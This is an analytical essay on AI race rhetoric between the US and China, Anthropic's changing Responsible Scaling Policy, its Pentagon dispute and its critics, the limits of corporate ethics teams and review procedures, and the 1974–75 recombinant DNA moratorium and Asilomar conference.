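According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Transformer, which takes the story from the New Yorker, adds that one official later decided Altman had been making a sales pitch.

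Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The same year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on features such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Companies and investors have since used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, has run advertisements about the race, and its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. In 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political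 fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

OpenAI also invoked China throughout its March 2025 advice to the White House on a national AI plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions and finds that every policy proposal refers to China, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the company's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds the same rhetoric in arguments against antitrust and privacy rules and for government support of the industry. Google also cited global competition when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

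People who agree that there is a race also draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China because it thinks democracies must stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company has a commercial interest in the policy it favors.

The Transformer article is by a co-author of the study it describes. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also supported researchers and congressional staff who worked on AI policy under Biden. Transformer discloses both facts. The article's quotations are good evidence that companies make the argument often and for many purposes, but they don't show that the companies are insincere. The article also acknowledges that some people who make the argument have legitimate concerns.

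Politicians sometimes make this argument too. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values. She calls the last one "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned the senators against the Chinese approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's historically market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies.

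Leach reads these statements as support for letting companies do as they please, but some of her examples are milder. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators to weigh concerns about security and misuse against preserving the American lead, which allows for some regulation. Leach also says that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her list puts only about half of the 21 in that category, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, both prominent critics of how companies develop AI. She groups quotations by theme without counting them, so her study shows how people made the argument but not how often.

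### Whether weaker rules would help to win

Abiri grants that AI raises real national security problems, and asks whether removing safety rules would solve them. He identifies three assumptions behind the view that it would: that a country can keep a lead once it has one, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that moving faster makes the country safer overall.

On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that fast, a country gains very little by giving up safety rules to move a few months faster. A defender of racing could use the same figures to argue that America can't afford to lose even a few months. That reply works if the leader's advantage will soon start to grow by itself, as the dominance doctrine predicts. Otherwise, the lead will keep passing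 between countries, and no particular month matters very much.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes partly from environmental law, where research has found that regulation usually does little damage to competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is a reason to doubt that every rule would cripple AI companies. It doesn't show that a particular AI rule would do little damage, and a mandatory pause would slow companies down. Supporters of the race argument have a stronger case against a pause that binds only Americans than against a requirement to publish test results.

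### Chinese models and Chinese intentions

Defenders of the argument are right that China has capable AI companies. In *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, SiliconANGLE (September 2026) reported Xiaomi's claim that its best model scored 46.3 on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That month, Artificial Analysis itself gave the leading American model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. Nobody can convert a gap of about 12 points directly into months, but a company this close can plausibly catch up if the leader stops for long enough.

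China's intentions are harder to judge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, concluded in his 2025 critique *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and largely agree with it. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival.

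Chinese policy documents mostly support this view. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan from March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

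But public plans are weak evidence about secret ones. The American government didn't announce in 1942 that it was building an atomic bomb, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing in public. The lack of a single large computing project is better evidence, because the chips it would need would be hard to hide.

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have also said they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent much less than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Their lower spending may reflect a shortage of money and chips rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, given how little of it they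 have. If that is why they hold back, they might invest more heavily in computing power once they had more chips.

The evidence so far indicates that China could probably build very powerful AI not long after the United States, and that its government may decide to try. This is a narrower claim than companies usually make. It is a good reason to watch what China does and to seek an agreement before its government decides, but not to assume that China would refuse one.

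### Racing to gain time for safety

Aschenbrenner argued that racing could make AI safer. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous work began, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support, since a competitor that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing the race.

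But the leader also has to choose to be careful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump said in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not attack first or steal enough to erase the lead, and would then accept America's terms.

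A company that races so that it can slow down later should say how large a lead would be enough. Otherwise, it can always decide that its lead is still too small. Anthropic has at least explicitly linked pausing to its lead. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company's revised scaling policy no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

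Governments can also use the race argument against a company that believes it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until February 27 to agree to the Pentagon's terms.

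Dario Amodei refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He began by stressing the importance of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic rivals, and noted that Anthropic had already put its models on classified networks. But he argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage by an adversary. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and the first courts to rule split over whether to suspend the measures while the cases continued.

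Both sides wanted America to stay ahead of China, so the race argument couldn't settle their disagreement. Amodei's position follows from the claim that a rival's victory would be worse, because people who fear Chinese dominance on account of surveillance and unaccountable force have a reason not to adopt those things to prevent it. The Pentagon could reply that in a democracy the elected government decides how to defend the country, and that an army can't depend on a supplier that might refuse an order in wartime. This is a reasonable argument about authority, but it doesn't explain why the government should stop civilian agencies from using one of the country's best models. Such a ban seems more likely to slow America down than to help it win.

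OpenAI's quick agreement shows that Anthropic was partly replaceable. But Anthropic's refusal forced a public argument about two uses of AI that the contract might otherwise have permitted without outsiders noticing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks about AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump met Xi Jinping. The governments planned another exchange by November. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

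China's willingness to talk is some evidence against the claim that it would never match American restraint, but neither government has promised any restraint. Talks can make each side think the other is more likely to hold back. That might be enough in the second game, where restraint becomes the better choice once a side believes the chance that the other will hold back is above one half. In the first game, talks would achieve nothing without inspections and penalties. An incident channel is useful in both games, because a government that can ask what happened is less likely to mistake a rival's accident for an attack.

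The two governments could also share safety research before they trust each other. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. However, a method that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful to an army. But many tests for dangerous behaviour would help a rival notice a problem while doing little to help it build a stronger model, and an American company could publish those without waiting for a treaty.

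## Ethics staff, research review and safety promises

An organisation can also answer an objection by setting up a procedure, which it can do without a rival's cooperation. It can hire staff to look for ethical problems, have researchers submit their work for review, or publish a promise about what it will do if its systems become dangerous. Critics often ask for such measures. Someone then has the job of dealing with their complaint, and a budget for it, and the work may continue after press coverage fades.

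But the organisation then decides what the objection means. If someone objects that a product shouldn't exist, the company may respond by appointing a team to measure how fair the product is. Outsiders can also see that a team exists much more easily than they can see what it achieves. This may lead to what sociologists call "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts a policy to satisfy outsiders while its daily work, or the results of that work, change little.

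To tell whether a procedure works or is only decorative, it helps to ask whether it can stop a project, who can waive it, and whether it has ever stopped one. A fire inspector, for example, can close a restaurant over the owner's objections, and has probably closed some. A suggestion box may be useful, but it gives nobody that power, so people shouldn't rely on it to prevent a fire.

### Ethics staff who have to persuade

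For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. The ethics workers mostly found engineers and product managers agreeable, and one of them, Kate, said that everybody told her they were happy to help. But the ethics workers lacked the authority to order changes, so they had to rely on persuasion. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and who needed to attend when he presented his results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

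Ethics staff usually failed to persuade teams to make changes that threatened a launch date. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious change meant missing the deadline. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would support her team in delaying a launch. Consultations went better at the design stage, when a team could still change direction easily.

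The companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. James was an intern at a company that depended on keeping people engaged, and his team wanted to slow down some features of its platform. They had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Teams that wanted to launch a feature didn't have to prove it was harmless, which made it easier to launch features whose effects were uncertain.

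James also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. This is especially difficult for someone whose influence depends on knowing the right people.

These conditions explain why ethics workers carry much of the risk themselves. Unless a company requires approval before a launch, a reviewer who says no looks like a colleague choosing to get in the way rather than someone doing her job, and the people she delays may lose a promotion. Dave left one company because he expected to be the person who noticed a problem just before or after a launch and had to act as a whistleblower without any protection. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said that the people most committed to the work often belonged to marginalised groups. They may therefore be more likely to speak up and have less protection when they do.

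Other employees may hardly know the ethics staff exist. Siva, a director outside ethics, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of an ethics team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had heard of one.

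Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frightened may have stayed away, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Only four of the interviews were with machine learning staff outside ethics, who might have explained why they sometimes rejected the ethics team's advice, some of which was probably wrong. But the interviews are good evidence that a company can have capable ethics staff with friendly colleagues and still leave nobody able to stop a product.

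A few participants said their companies had gone further and begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment showed that a use was sensitive, a committee had to approve the product. The participants mostly liked this. It makes a refusal less personal, because the engineer needs approval from a committee rather than from one colleague.

### The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

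Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Timnit Gebru's experience as evidence of the risk they were taking. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper about the dangers of ever larger language models. Google had a procedure for approving papers before publication, and that November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

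Gebru asked who had objected and why. She told her managers that if they didn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's diversity efforts and urging colleagues to stop writing documents that made no difference. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, and that she had to leave immediately because the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

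Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached the company's reviewers a day before the deadline, although they needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, answered that reviewers had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,200 Google employees soon signed a letter of protest.

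An employer doesn't have to accept an ultimatum, and Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research, but the usual remedy is to add it. An academic conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google was requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics. Google's review thus stopped papers about the risks of the technology, while its ethics team had no similar power over the technology itself.

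Google suspended Mitchell's access to its systems in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported that she was using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of Google mistreating Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

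Both accounts of Mitchell's dismissal could be true. She might have broken a reasonable rule about private data because she was collecting evidence against her employer. But Google was judging someone who had accused it of wrongdoing, and outsiders couldn't examine the files to decide whether it would have fired another employee for the same thing. On the day it fired Mitchell, Google also announced changes to how it reviewed papers and handled some employees' departures. Those changes may have helped later researchers, but they came too late to help the two people who had led the team.

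### Impact statements and codes of ethics

Conferences have less power over researchers than employers do, but they can reject papers. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a broader impact statement discussing the ethical aspects of their work and its possible effects on society. Authors who thought this didn't apply, for example because their work was an abstract theorem, could say so.

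In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos studied 300 of the statements. These covered topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and certain they were. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what the conference wanted. Authors have little reason to describe serious dangers in their own work if a vague sentence about possible misuse will satisfy the reviewers.

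In 2021 the conference stopped requiring authors to write a separate statement, but encouraged them to discuss negative effects. It also introduced a checklist and published ethical guidelines, and ethics reviewers could now recommend changes or, in serious cases, contribute to a rejection. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read 231 of that year's statements for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), and found that authors differed in how much control they thought they had over the harm their work might do.

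Under its recent rules, NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if it lacks the required checklist. On the checklist, authors must say whether they have discussed the work's good and bad effects, followed the conference's code of ethics, and put safeguards on any high-risk model or data they release. They may answer "no" and explain why. This leaves them a lot of freedom over how to handle these issues, which is reasonable for theoretical papers but less so for a tool that identifies people in a crowd.

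Conferences also review papers only after the researchers have finished the work, and the researchers can put a paper online whether or not the conference accepts it. Funders can step in earlier. Stanford has tried a system in which researchers can't receive certain grants until they have discussed their project's risks to society with a panel. In *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues report that 58 percent of the researchers they surveyed thought this had influenced the design of their project. The researchers may have been polite because they expected to face the panel again, but people plausibly change a plan more readily than a finished paper.

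Professional associations have tried to influence engineers more directly, by publishing codes of ethics. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites an experiment by McNamara and others on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists. McNamara's team gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories about ethical dilemmas at work. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their decisions with those of a control group. They found no evidence that the code made a difference.

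The code could still have a small effect that the experiment didn't detect. People who already know that they shouldn't hide a security flaw also don't need a code to learn it. The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that engineers behave badly because nobody has shown them the right principles.

This evidence is less relevant to the binding code that Strümke and colleagues proposed, which would protect engineers who refuse to act unethically. Someone who reads a story alone has no manager to refuse or job to lose. A code that could end an engineer's career might influence her even if she never read it in a laboratory, and might make her manager more careful about what he asks her to do.

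### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A company can commit itself to safety rules before anyone has a particular project to defend, as Anthropic tried to do in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of safety levels, an idea taken from biology, where laboratories that handle more dangerous germs have to take more precautions. For each level, Anthropic described capabilities to test for and precautions to have in place. If a model reached a level before the precautions were ready, the company would stop. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, notes that Anthropic might have had to pause even if its competitors carried on.

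As written, this could stop the company's most important project. But Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to protect its mission. The company has revised the policy several times. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against the most sophisticated insiders.

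The policy still changed that release, and a procedure can be worth having if it changes a product without stopping it. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so the company added stricter protections against misuse and theft.

In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. According to Exame, the company now says it will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

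Anthropic said that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist, told Time that the change wasn't a U-turn. The 2024 version partly supports him, because it already let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to a reckless rival. However, that was an exception for one kind of emergency, and it is now the normal rule.

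The company's reason is a version of the replaceability argument, and it has some force. But if every laboratory adopted the same rule and two were about equally advanced, neither would be clearly in the lead, so neither would have to consider slowing down, however dangerous their models were. The original promise was most valuable in that situation. It also gave rivals some reason to expect that Anthropic would stop, and might have made it easier for them to make a similar promise.

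People had also relied on the promise. An engineer might have joined Anthropic in 2023 because of it, and a legislator might have thought a law was less urgent. Anthropic had always said it could revise the policy, so changing it didn't break a contract with them. But people should give a promise much less weight from the start if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

Other critics think the policy addressed the wrong dangers from the start. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do, such as making ordinary errors. Fraudsters had also misused Claude. She thought the company was only dropping a "veneer of safety". Restoring the pause would not satisfy her, because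 a company could follow the 2023 policy perfectly and still release a chatbot that gives people bad advice.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. The company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its scaling policy. Someone who remembered only the 2023 version of that policy might have taken this as a promise to stop.

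On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people had signed when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the center's *AISN #86* later reported more than 1,000 signatories.

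The signatories disagree about nearly everything else. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whichever company built it. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) thinks the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, and that Verdon is more worried about Anthropic imposing safety rules on others than about it ignoring its own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. These motives are a reason to check the charges, and outsiders can check most of them.

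The charge about racing is well supported. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors that a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, could give it a competitive advantage. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

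The complaint that Anthropic had weakened its pledges is also true, but "quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0, because the company published the new policy and Kaplan discussed it with a major magazine. "Quietly" better describes the 2025 change to the security standard.

The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, including SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety tests. Exame notes that Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 the next year. According to the Center, Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

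Safety advocates also objected to Anthropic's own draft of a federal law, which they thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what they would look like as a bill (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That doesn't explain why Anthropic would offer Congress a weak draft as a starting point.

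Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The National asked about the Statement. Dario Amodei came closest to answering the next day, when he promised at the stock exchange that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. Taken literally, this promise is stronger than version 3.0 because he didn't limit it to times when Anthropic is ahead. If he meant it that way, the company could add it to the policy.

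He also compared AI's progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He said Anthropic might drive at only 90 and use the rest of its new capacity to build the model well. That would still be 50% faster than before, which won't reassure someone who thought 60 was already dangerous.

Amodei had given a fuller defence a few weeks before the Statement, when Nathan Calvin of Encode published a similar list of complaints. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering out biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety or principle, but not that its written policy forces it to. Calvin's complaint about version 3.0 of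 that policy was that the company had given up a binding commitment.

Some of Anthropic's natural critics may have stayed silent. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that many safety groups privately agreed with the Statement but felt they couldn't sign it without risking relationships or future funding. Nobody can check this without knowing which groups he meant. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and a group that hopes to receive some of that money has an obvious reason to be tactful. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, didn't sign because he thought the Statement was too strong.

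### Who can waive the promise

Anthropic's promises depend partly on who controls its board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively choose the other three. Dissolving the trust would require all seven co-founders to agree and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, pointed out that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could together remove the trust's power.

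That would be hard to arrange, since a single founder could prevent it. But the trust appoints directors and doesn't approve models. If the directors decide that version 3.0 permits a release, the trustees can object and later appoint different directors, but by then customers may be using the model.

Other laboratories have also left themselves room to relax their commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its Frontier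 Safety Framework that its decision to follow the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Each company can defend such a clause by pointing to the others, but one reckless developer could then lead them all to loosen their promises. A shared commitment could help if a company that kept it could be confident that the others would too.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026 with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own rules, which is better than relying on the company's own account. But the accord is weak because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce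 it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by letting the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons. The threat of a fine also gives the company a reason to promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on how it uses its models internally. If he is right, the document the state can enforce covers less than the one Anthropic shows to the public. Lawmakers could fix this by specifying what a framework has to cover.

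### What a record of approvals can show

*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. So the companies can stop a project, but it is harder to establish whether their written procedures made them do it. A chief executive who pauses a project because he is worried may not do so next time, if he is less worried or someone else has his job.

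Critics often conclude that a review procedure is decorative if it has never stopped a project. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many projects the procedure has covered. If one project in 20 is bad enough that an honest reviewer should stop it, there is about a 60 percent chance that the first ten projects include no bad ones, so a clean record at that point shows very little. After 100 projects, the chance is less than 1 percent. A laboratory that has reviewed only ten major models can therefore fairly ask for patience, but if a company has reviewed hundreds of product launches without delaying any, its reviewers probably can't say no.

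A long clean record may also have an innocent explanation. Teams may fix problems early, or drop a bad idea because they know the reviewers would reject it. If so, the company should be able to give examples of what its reviewers changed. Each year it could publish how many projects they examined, changed, delayed or stopped, and how often an executive overruled them. Few of these numbers would help a competitor. Ethics staff like Dave would benefit too, since executives might overrule them less often if they had to report it each time.

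## When researchers stop or change the work

Researchers sometimes stop or change their work after someone objects, but the objection isn't always the reason. An accident, a failed test, a new law or high costs can lead to the same decision. Looking at what happened just before the decision, and at researchers who faced the same objection but carried on, helps identify the cause.

### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

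Some biologists objected to recombinant DNA research several years before Weizenbaum discussed it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried that the hybrid could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria. Donald Fredrickson took part in the history he describes, since he later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research.

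By 1973 the technique was much easier. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and inserted them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described their work at a conference that June, two researchers from Cambridge in England asked to discuss the hazards. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee, and the Academy asked Berg to lead it.

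In July 1974 the committee published a letter in the journal Science. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- making bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins, in ways that didn't already exist
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other viruses

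They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to give up some worthwhile experiments.

Nobody had fallen ill, and no law required the pause. The objections came from other biologists who had no part in Berg's project but whose competence he could hardly question. Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but according to Berg they all observed it.

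The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research probably held because each scientist gave up little. The letter proposing it covered only some experiments, and the promised meeting was seven months away. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were giving up experiments they were better placed than almost anyone to do. Scientists who waited could also expect their rivals to wait.

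### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. The scientists had to decide whether to end the moratorium and on what terms. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, thought his own working group was too relaxed about animal viruses and wrote a minority report alone.

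Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, helped the scientists agree by championing "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists had mostly argued about whether to do an experiment, and could now discuss how to do it safely.

On the third evening, the lawyer Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might even have final authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's proposal that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. Only four or five opposed the statement as a whole, including Watson and Joshua Lederberg, who reviewed Weizenbaum's book the following year.

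No legislature had yet acted when the Asilomar participants accepted rules. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, concludes that they did so because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. Berg wrote more gently, in the 2004 essay *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. They still wanted scientists to put off the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms, and they expected to revise the rules as they learned more.

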